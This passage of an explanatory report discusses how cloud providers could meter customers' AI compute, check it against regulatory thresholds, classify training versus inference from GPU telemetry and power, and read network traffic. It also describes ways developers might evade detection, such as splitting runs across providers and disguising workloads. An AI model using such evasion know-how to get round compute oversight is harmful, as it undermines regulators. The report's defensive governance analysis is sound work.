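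AWS's GPU activity figure is the wrong measurement to use as *a* in this formula, because it shows how long a chip was busy rather than how hard it worked. For Example Labs, it would be close to 100 percent throughout the 26 days, which would give 8.7 × 10^24 operations, two and a half times the correct number. Crusoe's figure for 16-bit operations per second is much closer to what the formula needs.

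Accelerators also have performance counters, which count events such as executed instructions. The H100's counters include arithmetic operations, so in principle a provider could read a customer's compute use directly from them. Ansari considers performance counters the cheapest basis for metering because they already exist, but also the weakest against a dishonest user. They were designed for debugging and are accessible through the chip's firmware.

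Where a provider can't read activity or counters, it can estimate operations from the data moving in and out of the accelerator's memory:

operations ≈ bytes moved × operations per byte

The second term depends on the task. In training, a chip typically processes a large batch of examples at once and uses each number it fetches many times. When generating text for a few users, it must read much of the model from memory for every word or fragment of a word, and it does little arithmetic with each number. The provider therefore needs some idea of what the customer was doing to make the conversion.

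Power is cruder still, but a provider can measure it without access to the customer's system. The calculation is:

operations ≈ energy used × operations per joule

The provider can find the operations per joule by running known jobs on the same hardware. If a test H100 drew 650 watts while doing 4 × 10^14 operations per second, it did about 6 × 10^11 operations per joule. Example Labs' accelerators used 5.8 × 10^12 joules in their 26 busy days, which gives about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. Heim and colleagues caution that power does not rise in proportion to performance, and that moving data uses energy, as arithmetic does. A calibration from one kind of job could be badly wrong for another. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found, using simulated data, that power readings can also help with the separate problem of identifying training.

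Heim and colleagues recommend combining several measurements, since most of them say little alone.

### An upper limit for any one job

Both methods estimate the total compute a customer used. That total is an upper limit for any single workload on those machines, even if the provider doesn't know what was running. The counters used in the empirical method record every operation the chip performs, including those for tests, failed attempts and other jobs, and the provider can't be sure which operations contributed to a particular model.

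The theoretical method gives a true upper limit only if the provider sets utilisation (u) to 1 and P to the speed of the fastest number format the customer could have used. If the provider assumes 34 percent utilisation and the customer achieves 50 percent, the real total is about 47 percent higher than the estimate. Example Labs paid for 2,879,040 accelerator-hours, so the upper limit on its compute use is 1.0 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic and 2.1 × 10^25 in 8-bit.

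An upper limit on compute can show that a customer stayed below a rule's threshold, but not that it broke the rule. From the invoice alone, the provider knows that Example Labs did not train a model with 10^26 operations on these machines, so it doesn't need to look further for a rule with that threshold. To rule out 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, it also needs the activity readings, which put the main job at about a third of that threshold. Even then, the provider can't rule out that the job continued on another company's hardware.

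The provider can sometimes lower the limit by looking at where the machines are. Heim and colleagues note that two nodes can take part in the same parallel job only if they can communicate. If a customer's accelerators are in three separate clusters, the provider might therefore calculate a limit for each cluster instead of adding them together. Doing so has become riskier. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) across continents, using training methods that need little communication. Such models are small by the leading developers' standards, but they show that separate clusters can work on the same job.

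### Why the rate matters too

A customer using 60,000 H100s at 34 percent utilisation does about 1.7 × 10^24 operations a day and passes the threshold of 10^26 on the 58th day. Egan and Heim wanted providers to track accumulated chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the threshold, to alert them earlier. With a warning at one half, the provider would be alerted to this customer after 29 days, although it could have calculated the customer's rate on the first day.

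Heim and colleagues think that providers should estimate both figures, mainly because of compute structuring. If a customer trains part of a model with one account or provider and continues with another, each total may stay below the threshold. But the customer still needs fast machines at each stage. Doing 10^26 operations in 90 days takes an average of 1.3 × 10^19 per second, and the cluster in the example manages 2.0 × 10^19. A provider that hosted it for 30 days would have recorded only 5.2 × 10^25 operations, about half the threshold, but the rate would have been high enough to attract attention throughout. Adding up the parts would still require records from more than one account or company.

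Besides a total, Biden's order set a rate threshold, requiring companies to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that speed would take about 101,000 H100s at their dense 16-bit peak. The 60,000-chip cluster could pass 10^26 operations in two months, but its peak of 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second would be well below the threshold. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that the threshold was too high to cover every cluster suitable for frontier training. In 8-bit arithmetic, the 60,000-chip cluster has a peak of 1.2 × 10^20 and would be above the threshold, so a rate is ambiguous unless the rule specifies a number format.

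Providers also can't use the rate of compute use as a substitute for the total. A developer with 20,000 H100s at the same utilisation would reach 10^26 operations in a little under six months, and that rate might not stand out among a large provider's customers.

### Different work, same total

The main shortcoming of a total is that it doesn't show what the customer used the compute for. Heim and colleagues give the example of a set of machines that could perform the same number of operations for one training run, several small ones or a deployed model. The theoretical method also counts idle time, such as Example Labs' four days, because it assumes the same average utilisation for the entire rental.

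The total compute used for inference reflects how many copies of a model are running and how quickly they produce output, which Heim and colleagues think could be relevant to the risk from a dangerous model. But training thresholds don't count inference compute, so the provider first has to separate inference from training.

Reinforcement learning makes even that division difficult. The model produces many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the software adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and on the hardware it looks much like answering customers' questions, but the model needs these attempts to train on. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) describe how newer training methods rely heavily on this kind of computation,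 and propose counting everything that contributes directly to adjusting a deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions.

The European Commission adopted a similar definition in its 2025 guidelines. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a developer has to count the compute used for pre-training (the first and usually largest stage), fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, meaning training examples produced by a model. Generating synthetic data is a form of inference, so a provider that subtracted everything resembling inference would report too little. If it subtracted nothing, its total would include inference for the developer's ordinary business. The provider can't separate the two on its own, because only the developer knows which generated text it later used for training.

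*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would count still more, including all the computation a developer uses on the way to the final system, even on abandoned branches of a training run. The main purpose is to cover distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The paper gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. That budget left out the training of DeepSeek's more powerful R1 model, which the company had partly distilled to make V3.

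Casper and colleagues would exempt computation used to create openly available resources, and work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing for national security dangers. A provider could not apply the second exemption itself, because hardware measurements don't distinguish safety tests from other tests. The provider's hardware counters do include repeated calculations and multiplications by zero, which Casper and colleagues want to count. A developer calculating compute from the model's design might omit them.

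The provider's figure is thus better suited to checking a developer's declaration than to replacing it. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) describes two ways for developers to estimate training compute, one based on the hardware, much like the methods above, and one based on the model's architecture. A common approximation for language models is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 operations. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the results of the two approaches as one way to verify a declaration. If the provider measured 9 × 10^24 operations, repeated calculations and experiments might explain the gap. If it measured 9 × 10^25, the developer would have a much larger gap to explain.

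### Should an operation count trigger legal duties?

In June 2025, Moon and colleagues at the research organisation RAND published a game-theoretic study of compute-based detection. Game theory analyses how each party chooses its best action given what the others are likely to do. A game-theoretic analysis of a threshold assumes that a developer who wants to avoid scrutiny knows the rule and adapts to it. Moon and colleagues found that duties tied only to operation counts can leave training undetected.

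Ansari reports the example of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022. Training BLOOM took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, which a developer could in theory present as 58 separate workloads of 10^22 operations each. An authority that looked only at the size of each workload would notice nothing unusual. The RAND researchers recommend combining compute-based detection with independent methods, such as know-your-customer checks. They also discuss other signals, including BLOOM's electricity use of about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training.

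BLOOM is small by current standards. Its whole training run used about a seventeenth of the computation set by the EU's threshold, so a developer would have no reason to split it up today. The arithmetic also ignores the practical difficulty of splitting a process in which each step depends on the one before. Heim and colleagues had argued a year earlier that a well-placed threshold could deter developers from splitting training runs at the frontier, though they listed the practice among the problems that still needed research. A new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much computation as the last, so if the threshold is just above existing models, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each part below it, and few companies can host such work.

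Their argument is convincing for a run ten times the threshold but much less so for a run only twice the threshold, which two or three providers could handle. It also assumes that each provider can tell which accounts belong to the same customer. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* examines a range of evasion scenarios and concludes that providers could probably detect them, given realistic assumptions about what providers can observe. This is compatible with RAND's result because the paper's detection method does more than compare each workload with a threshold.

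Other critics doubt that the number of operations is worth measuring. The researcher Sara Hooker, whose work Ansari cites, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds written into law are likely to fail. Developers can improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which adds nothing to the training total. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in pre-training, but can change what a model does. Puri, another researcher Ansari cites, warns that lowering the threshold to include small models would disrupt a great deal of harmless academic and commercial work.

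Erben and colleagues accept that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, but they still consider training compute the best available proxy before a model is released. A developer can estimate it in advance, outsiders can check it, and it rises with cost, so the rules fall on companies that can afford them. They recommend using a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, rather than to mark a fixed level of danger, which means the threshold has to be updated. According to Ansari, they favour raising the EU's figure to 10^26, with periodic reviews. The compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a fixed threshold that only the largest model exceeds today would be about a tenth of the largest model's compute in 20 months.

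The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also argues for using a threshold as a first filter that leads to further scrutiny. At 34 percent utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 83 million H100-hours, which would cost $165 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. An invoice could therefore be enough to exclude almost every customer of a cloud provider from further checks.

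This defence works better against Hooker's objection than against RAND's. A threshold that only decides whom to examine can be useful even if it measures danger poorly, because the examination comes afterwards. But a developer whose recorded totals stay below the threshold is never examined. One remedy is to check customers' identities earlier, based on the hardware they request. Heim and colleagues propose verifying any customer that requests a configuration capable of training a frontier model efficiently, which a provider can do before the customer runs anything. Casper and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for money spent, so that either threshold may catch a project the other misses. A provider could easily apply the spending threshold to its own charges, because the amount is on the invoice and doesn't depend on assumptions about utilisation or number format.

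## Telling AI training from other work

To find out whether Example Labs' main job counts towards a training threshold, the provider has to judge what kind of work it was from how the machines behaved.

Researchers have built classifiers, programs that automatically distinguish AI training from other work. Recent ones are correct about 97 or 98 percent of the time in tests, but those tests used only one to eight chips. Even a small error rate can also produce more false alarms than correct alarms if most of a provider's customers are not training AI.

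### The pattern of a training run

Each training step consists of a forward pass through the model, a backward pass that computes how to adjust it, and an optimizer update that makes the adjustment. Inference needs only the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points out that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much as just processing it.

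The phases also use the chip differently. The forward and backward passes are mostly arithmetic and draw a lot of power. During the update, the chip does little arithmetic with each number it fetches, so it spends much of its time waiting for memory, and its power draw briefly dips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that this dip was the clearest sign of training on a single chip.

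In a large cluster, power also falls when the chips stop computing to combine their results. Kimpson and colleagues use published measurements of large installations to describe a cycle that repeats about once a second. The chips compute for 55 to 80 percent of each cycle, and their power draw drops by about 30 percent while they communicate.

Other signs take hours or days to appear. A training run usually keeps the same chips busy day and night, with their memory nearly full. The software periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and activity may drop while it does. If one server fails, the others usually have to stop too, and they all restart from the last checkpoint. Inference for the public rises and falls with demand. In each request, reading the prompt ("prefill") is heavy on arithmetic, while generating the reply ("decode") depends mainly on memory speed.

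None of these signs is unique to training. A company that uses a finished model to summarise ten million stored documents will also keep its chips busy all night. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a simple rule based on the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic could identify training. They measured 286 configurations of other work on an H100, and 101 (35 percent) fell within the range typical of training. Some configurations in which a model was reading prompts had almost the same ratio as training. They concluded that a classifier has to use changes in the readings over time.

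### How a classifier works

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is a good example because it uses only measurements that Nvidia's standard management library provides.

1. **Samples.** A program reads nine counters on each chip once a second, covering activity, memory, power, temperature, clock speeds and traffic to the rest of the server. It divides the readings into 30-second windows, so each window contains 270 numbers per chip.
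2. **Features.** The program summarises each window in 166 numbers. Of these, 117 are ordinary statistics, such as the average and spread of each counter. Another 15 compare activity, memory and power with their own values 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds earlier, which helps to reveal repetition. The rest include the trend in memory use and the share of time the chip was idle.
3. **Labelled examples.** The researchers run programs whose purpose they know and label every window as training or something else.
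4. **Fitting.** An algorithm builds 400 decision trees from the examples. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount. Together the trees form a "random forest", which gives each new window a probability that it is training.
5. **Threshold.** The user decides how high the probability must be before the window counts as training. A lower threshold catches more training and also flags more innocent work.
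6. **Testing.** The researchers try the classifier on runs they left out of the fitting. All windows from one run have to stay on the same side of this division, because they resemble each other and would make the test too easy.

Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to set the classifier's threshold low and accept more false alarms, and a cloud company to set it high to avoid flagging legitimate customers.

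For practical use, one recommendation is to classify workloads in two stages. The first random forest separates AI from other work, such as graphics or cryptocurrency mining. The second separates training from inference without using absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed, because it might otherwise rely on the typical power draw of one type of chip and fail on another.

Accuracy is the share of all windows that the classifier labels correctly. Recall is the share of training windows that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-training windows that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged windows that are training. Precision matters most to a customer contacted by the provider's compliance department, and it depends heavily on how common training is.

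### What the 95 percent figure measured

Discussions of monitoring by cloud providers have cited the 95 percent accuracy reported in research on the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster. That figure doesn't measure how well a classifier separates training from inference.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, released records of 3,430 labelled jobs, all of which were AI training. The jobs trained 26 variants of neural networks from ten families, such as image classifiers and small language models. The task was to identify which of the 26 a chip was training from one minute of readings from seven GPU sensors, which covered activity, memory, temperature and power. The best of the initial methods, a random forest, got 93 percent right.

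That result came from a minute of data from the middle of each job. Using the first minute, the same method got only 82 percent right. Tang and colleagues suggest that the chips were still loading and preparing data then, which looks much the same for any model. So a provider should not judge a job by its start.

In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques for Downstream Machine Learning* (2022), Weiss, McDonald and colleagues raised the accuracy above 95 percent by summarising each whole job instead of a short sample. Their test was probably somewhat too easy. Many jobs used several GPUs, and the researchers split the 19,481 GPU records at random instead of by job, so records from the same job could be in both the training and test sets.

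Tang and colleagues showed that readings from ordinary sensors reveal enough about the work on a chip to distinguish closely related models. The labelled jobs included no computing other than machine learning, so they could not show that the two can be told apart, although Rahman and Tajdari cite the work as having shown this. The result is encouraging for classification, but customers may object to their provider being able to guess the type of model they are training.

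### Nine counters, read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether training can be told apart from other work, which is the distinction that matters for a training threshold. They made 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, using up to eight GPUs at once. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, including scientific simulation, video processing and idle chips. The largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters.

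With 30-second windows, the classifier was 98.2 percent accurate. It recognised 98.9 percent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others as training. Five-second windows worked almost as well, so detection can be fast. The choice of algorithm mattered more than the window length. A simple linear method reached only 89.8 percent accuracy with the same features, because combinations of readings distinguish training from other work.

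Nearly half of the training runs were disguised. The classifier's accuracy can fall to 43 percent on kinds of disguised work that were not in its training data.

The classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar hardware depended on which GPUs the researchers used to fit it. With examples from one data-centre model, it was more than 90 percent accurate on another, but with examples from one consumer model, it was often less than 50 percent accurate on data-centre models. With examples from eight models, it was at least 99.4 percent accurate on the ninth. The last result is more relevant to a large provider, which has many types of chip and can record examples on all of them.

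The result for the ninth GPU may also be too optimistic. Rahman and Tajdari ran many of the same programs on several GPUs, so the classifier had probably been trained on a program's data from other chips before it was tested on that program on the ninth. A provider has to classify new programs as well as programs on new chips. When they instead left one ordinary program at a time out of the training data, accuracy on that program averaged 97.6 percent.

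Many providers don't collect the data that this classifier needs. Crusoe's and Amazon's standard readings are at least a minute apart, so many 30-second windows would contain no reading. Rahman and Tajdari leave tests of other sampling rates to future work. At one reading a minute, a provider could still see that 4,000 chips had been busy for 26 days, which is evidence in itself. But it couldn't expect 98 percent accuracy from a method designed for one reading a second.

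Collecting the data would be practical. Nine counters on 4,000 chips produce 36,000 readings a second, or about 3.1 billion a day. CoreWeave already collects more than that every minute across its customers. The provider wouldn't need to store the readings for long, since it could calculate the probability for each window and keep only that.

### Measuring the electricity directly

Gargiulo and Kulp used a single signal, the electric current flowing into one Nvidia H200. They clamped a probe around its power cables and recorded the current 10 million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 25 kinds of non-AI work and 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. They recorded each model during inference and during three forms of training.

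The classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, on language models that were not used to fit it. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55 percent of the time. Very fast sampling added little, because almost all of the useful signal lay below 20,000 cycles a second. Accuracy was still 95 percent at about 38,000 readings a second.

The recordings were cleaner than a provider's data would be. Every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update. The inference recordings contained forward passes with the same batch sizes as training, but no text generation. The two kinds of recording differed only in the task, so the comparison isolates the effect of training well, but it omits a large part of a commercial language model's workload.

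Gargiulo and Kulp designed the probe for an inspector who doesn't trust the operator of the machines. An ordinary cloud provider would rarely need the probe because it owns the servers. The probe is more relevant to companies that train on their own hardware, such as Google and Meta, because a government could read it without relying on the company's records.

Clamping a probe to every GPU would be a large project. Kimpson and colleagues studied whether one meter for a whole site could be enough. They had no measurements from a real site, so they used simulated ones. In their simulation, either a large training run or a large inference service used 90 percent of the site's peak AI power, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest.

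Their method looks for the cycle that repeats about once a second. The cycle's speed drifts as chips heat up or network links become congested, which causes trouble for methods that look for a fixed frequency. One such method caught 98 percent of training runs with a perfectly steady cycle but only 59 percent after a small drift. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a moving signal. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames, measures the strength of each frequency in every frame, and looks for a path through the frames with the highest score:

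V = (total contrast along the path − total jumps) ÷ number of frames

Contrast is the logarithm of how far a frequency's power stands above the typical level in that frame. A jump is a change in frequency between frames, counted in steps of one sixteenth of a cycle per second. A training run produces a strong frequency that moves slowly, so its path has high contrast and few jumps. In one example, simulated inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

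The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs when its threshold was set so that 1 percent of simulated sites without a large training run raised a false alarm. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. Nvidia's built-in one-second power averages are unsuitable because they blur the cycle. Rahman and Tajdari's once-a-second readings can't show the cycle directly either, so their classifier must rely largely on other patterns.

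The simulated training is better founded than the simulated inference, on which the false-alarm rate depends. Kimpson and colleagues took the main training parameters from published measurements, but they built the inference model from descriptions of how serving software works and have not checked it against real recordings. They also list ordinary work that could set off the detector, such as servers that only read prompts, large batches of offline inference and requests that arrive at regular intervals. In measurements of a real A100 chip, the power-management system itself produced a slow rhythm whenever the load varied.

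### Twenty training jobs in a thousand

Suppose 20 of a provider's 1,000 large jobs are training. If Rahman and Tajdari's error rates applied to whole jobs, the classifier would catch 98.9 percent of the training jobs, or nearly all 20. It would also flag 3.06 percent of the other 980, or about 30 jobs. Only 40 percent of the roughly 50 flagged jobs would be training.

In their test data, precision was 97.4 percent. The classifier is the same in both cases, but their reported rates imply that more than half of the test windows were training. The general formula is:

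precision = r × p ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Here r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and p is the share of jobs that are training.

| Training jobs in 1,000 | Caught | Other jobs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 31 | 6% |
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| 200 | 198 | 24 | 89% |
| 540 | 534 | 14 | 97% |

Which row of the table applies depends on which customers the provider examines. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training in 2025, so a provider that examined only OpenAI's jobs might be near the bottom of the table. A provider that examined every customer with a few hundred GPUs could be near the top. Using compute accounting to exclude small jobs first therefore leaves fewer jobs for the classifier to flag wrongly.

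The example treats each job as a single 30-second window, but a day contains 2,880 of them. At an error rate of 3.06 percent, an inference job that ran all day would have about 88 windows that looked like training. If one such window were enough to flag a job, the provider would flag almost every long inference job. A sensible provider would combine the windows, for instance by flagging a job only if most of them looked like training. If errors were random from window to window, this would remove nearly all the false alarms within minutes.

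False alarms probably don't occur at random. An inference program that resembles training will often still resemble it hours later, because it is doing the same work. Kimpson and colleagues partly accounted for this by simulating 24-hour days in which the background jobs stayed the same. They converted each five-minute score into a measure of evidence and multiplied these measures together over the day. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the method raised three false alarms. Counting every five-minute alarm at the 1 percent rate would have produced about three a day. The improvement is large, but the simulation included no customer whose legitimate work happened to have a one-second rhythm.

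A provider's staff can resolve most of the remaining cases, because 50 flagged jobs are few enough to examine individually. They can check the scheduler's job list if there is one, look at how the customer has used its machines in the past, and ask the customer. The error rate would be much more serious if a law required automatic reports to a government, because 30 of the 50 reports would concern companies that had not trained anything.

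### Comparing the work with a declaration

A provider can also ask customers in advance what they plan to run. In the example, suppose 19 of the 20 training customers answer truthfully and one says it is running inference. The classifier still flags 50 jobs, but 19 match their declarations. That leaves 31 jobs to investigate, one of which is undeclared training.

So declarations reduce the work and make the remaining alarms less likely to be correct. They are still useful because they give the provider a specific statement to check, and a customer that made a false one can't later claim it was never asked. They also let the provider compare a job with examples of the work the customer declared, instead of with examples of training.

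*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this approach on one H200 running a small, 168-million-parameter language model. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. An algorithm learned the patterns of this work from recordings of the current that included no AI training, then flagged five-second windows that didn't match. An alarm began when it flagged three of five consecutive windows.

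The method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the training windows. In a separate day of recordings, it detected all 188 episodes of undeclared training that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

Nearly all of those 8.8 hours were idle time. The monitor raised no alarm during text generation, but Kimpson tested only about 28 minutes of it, which isn't enough to rule out a rate of six alarms an hour. If each of 4,000 chips raised one alarm every 8.8 hours, the provider would receive about 450 an hour, so it would have to look for alarms that many chips raise at once.

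The recordings of declared work also need to include idle time and cover more than one day. When Kimpson left idle time out, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time. That mistake is easy to notice, but with another faulty set-up the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on the declared work. Kimpson therefore recommends regularly testing the monitor with work known to be training. A monitor based on a few minutes of recordings from one day flagged, on average, 29 percent of ordinary text generation on other days.

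An alarm from this method indicates undeclared work, which may not be AI training. The monitor was in alarm for 99.8 percent of the time the chip ran undeclared non-AI work. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to ask questions but doesn't establish a violation. The method would be a nuisance for a cloud provider whose customers change their software every week, as AI developers do. It would suit a customer with a stable service much better.

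The same study shows that classifiers fitted by someone else can be unreliable on new recordings. Kimpson applied two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp to the new recordings, which came from the same model of GPU as the original data. One labelled 100 percent of the declared prompt reading as training, and the other labelled 2.4 percent. This is surprising because Gargiulo and Kulp's own examples of inference were forward passes of a similar kind. A user could not have worked out from the classifiers' original data which one to trust.

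Before these experiments, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that classifying work from signals such as power use would probably be difficult if a well-resourced state were trying to defeat the check. Temporary access to the code would make it easier, because inspectors could record correctly labelled examples of the actual work. A cloud provider has an easier task with most customers, who want to keep their contracts and may agree to a supervised test run. The provider could record the machines during that run without reading the code.

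### From eight chips to thousands

The experiments that separate training from inference, or from declared work, were far smaller than a frontier training run.

| Study | Hardware | Largest model trained | Inference included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | One to eight Nvidia GPUs | 70 billion parameters | Many models, but no service with many simultaneous users |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 21 billion | Forward passes, no text generation |
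| Kimpson | One H200 | 168 million | Prompt reading and text generation by one small model |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated site | None in the detection tests | Mathematical model |

Large training runs should be easier to recognise than training on a single chip. Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed the power draw of one A100 by only a few watts out of 370, but a single chip has no other chips to wait for. In a synchronised cluster, the chips all slow down together. If the power draw of 10,000 chips dips by the same amount at the same moment, the total dip is 10,000 times as large, while unrelated fluctuations in those chips add up to only about 100 times the fluctuation of one. Size and duration are also evidence, since few customers have any other reason to keep 20,000 connected chips fully busy for two months.

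Recognising large-scale inference correctly may be harder. Rahman and Tajdari list gaps in their data, including data processing and services with many users. Large providers host many of both. Some operators also dedicate whole groups of servers to processing prompts, the kind of inference that most resembles training. The 3.06 percent false-positive rate comes from a test without such services, so the real rate could be considerably higher or lower.

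Another gap is that all the experiments used Nvidia hardware, but Anthropic does much of its work on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, which have different sensors and software. Training on those chips still requires forward passes, backward passes and weight updates, so a classifier should be possible, but Amazon or Google would have to fit and test it.

Ansari warns that classification works only while training and inference remain distinct, and that they may become harder to separate as they converge. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, because the model spends much of its training time generating attempts, which is inference. Rahman and Tajdari don't list reinforcement learning among their ordinary training runs, and Gargiulo and Kulp don't include it in their three forms of training. A provider might see long periods that look like inference, interrupted by updates to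 the model, or see the two on separate groups of machines. In the second case, it could identify the group doing the updates but miss most of the computation that contributed to the model.

The cloud companies are in the best position to find out how well this works at scale. Amazon, Google and Microsoft train their own models and also run very large inference services, so they could correctly label months of their own telemetry without looking at any customer's code. Outside researchers can't easily do the same. Kimpson and colleagues used a simulation partly because measurements of whole facilities are proprietary.

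## What network traffic reveals

A provider that has recognised a training run on its own machines still doesn't know whether the run also uses machines in another building or another company's data centre. Chips that train one model together have to exchange data, so network traffic is the most direct evidence of which machines are working together.

Training traffic is easiest to recognise inside a cluster, where its volume is enormous. Less traffic passes between sites, and since 2023 researchers have developed training methods that cut it by a factor of hundreds or more.

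### Where a provider can measure traffic

Accelerators in the same server, or in some newer designs the same rack, exchange data over special links such as NVLink. This data never reaches the ordinary network, so only counters on the chips and their dedicated switches can measure it. Other data sent between servers passes through a network card and one or more switches, all of which count the bytes. The provider may be unable to read the card's count if the customer controls the server's operating system, but it can always read the counts on its own switches.

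AI clusters commonly move data between servers by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one server's network card writes directly into another server's memory. The operating system doesn't handle the individual packets, so a monitoring program that relies on the operating system's figures can miss most of a training run's traffic.

Whether ordinary flow records include RDMA traffic depends on the type of network and on where the provider makes the records. Flow records normally list internet protocol (IP) addresses, so they don't cover InfiniBand, which has its own addressing system. The current version of the main alternative, RDMA over Converged Ethernet, puts the data in IP packets. A switch that produces flow records can include these packets, but software on the server may miss them. An empty flow record is therefore poor evidence that two servers exchanged nothing. A switch's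 byte counters are more reliable because they count all traffic, but they don't show where it went. Google's figures for traffic between blocks of a cluster provide some of that information.

Traffic between a provider's sites, and between a site and the internet, passes through routers at the edge of each site. Most of this traffic is IP packets, so flow records are more useful here. Routers often record only a sample of packets to reduce processing, which can miss a brief exchange but not a long, heavy one. At 1,500 bytes per packet, a petabyte is about 670 billion packets, and a router that samples one in 10,000 would still record about 67 million of them.

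| Traffic | Where the provider can measure it | What ordinary flow records show |
|---|---|---|
| Between chips in one server or rack | Counters on the chips and their dedicated switches | Nothing |
| Between servers in a cluster | Network cards and switches | Nothing on InfiniBand; on Ethernet, it depends on where the provider makes the records |
| Between the provider's sites | Routers at the edge of each site | Addresses, volume and timing |
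| To and from the internet | Border routers and billing meters | The customer's address, the outside address, volume and timing |

Encryption hides the content of this traffic, but the provider can still see the endpoints, volume and timing of a transfer. Routers need readable addresses to deliver the packets, and an encrypted file is about as large as the original and leaves at the same time. The provider can't tell whether 2 terabytes of encrypted data are model updates or a film archive. An address also only identifies a place on a network. If the other end is in a different company's cloud, the provider can usually find out which company it is, but not which of that company's customers is renting the machine.

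### Why training produces regular exchanges

Developers can divide a training run among chips in several ways, and each produces its own traffic:

- Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and different examples to process. After every step, the groups average their adjustments, so each group sends and receives about as much data as the model itself contains.
- Pipeline parallelism puts different layers of the model on different chips. The chips pass intermediate results forward for every token and corrections back.
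- Tensor parallelism divides the calculations within a single layer. The chips have to combine partial results many times per step, so developers usually keep this traffic on the fastest links, inside a server or rack.
- Expert parallelism is for models made of many specialised parts, called experts. The software sends each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs.

A large run usually combines several of these methods, and the same exchanges recur at every step. Scher and Thiergart estimated how much traffic data parallelism creates, using details Meta published about Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. Meta did most of the training with H100s in groups of 128, and each group held one copy of the model. At two bytes per parameter, one set of adjustments is about 810 gigabytes. A step took about 6.2 seconds, so each group had to send about 131 gigabytes per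 second and receive the same amount.

The same 128 chips would need to receive far less data if they were answering users' questions. Even if they only read prompts, the fastest part of inference, they would need an estimated 85 kilobytes of text per second. The training figure is 1.5 million times as high. The gap is this large because a token of text takes up about two bytes, while the model has 405 billion parameters.

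Both rates are calculated from published speeds and sizes, not measured at Meta's switches. Most published measurements are of timing. Power readings from large installations show the chips pausing about once a second to combine results, and developers who have trained models over the internet have reported how long their exchanges took. These measurements support the regular pattern but don't confirm the number of bytes.

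The comparison with inference also applies only to traffic that enters or leaves a group of chips. Inference can generate heavy traffic within the group too, because a large model has to be split across several chips. Operators that use separate servers for reading prompts and generating replies must also move each request's intermediate results between them. A provider that looked only at how busy its switches were could mistake this traffic for training.

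Training and public inference produce quite different traffic at the edge of the site. A public inference service exchanges small messages with many outside addresses, and its traffic rises and falls with demand. Images and video make the messages larger but don't change that pattern. A training run confined to one site needs little communication with outside networks while it is under way. Heim and colleagues list limited traffic to and from outside networks among the expected signs of frontier training. They also suggest using the volume and timing of outside traffic to judge whether machines elsewhere took part in the training.

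### Two sites training one model

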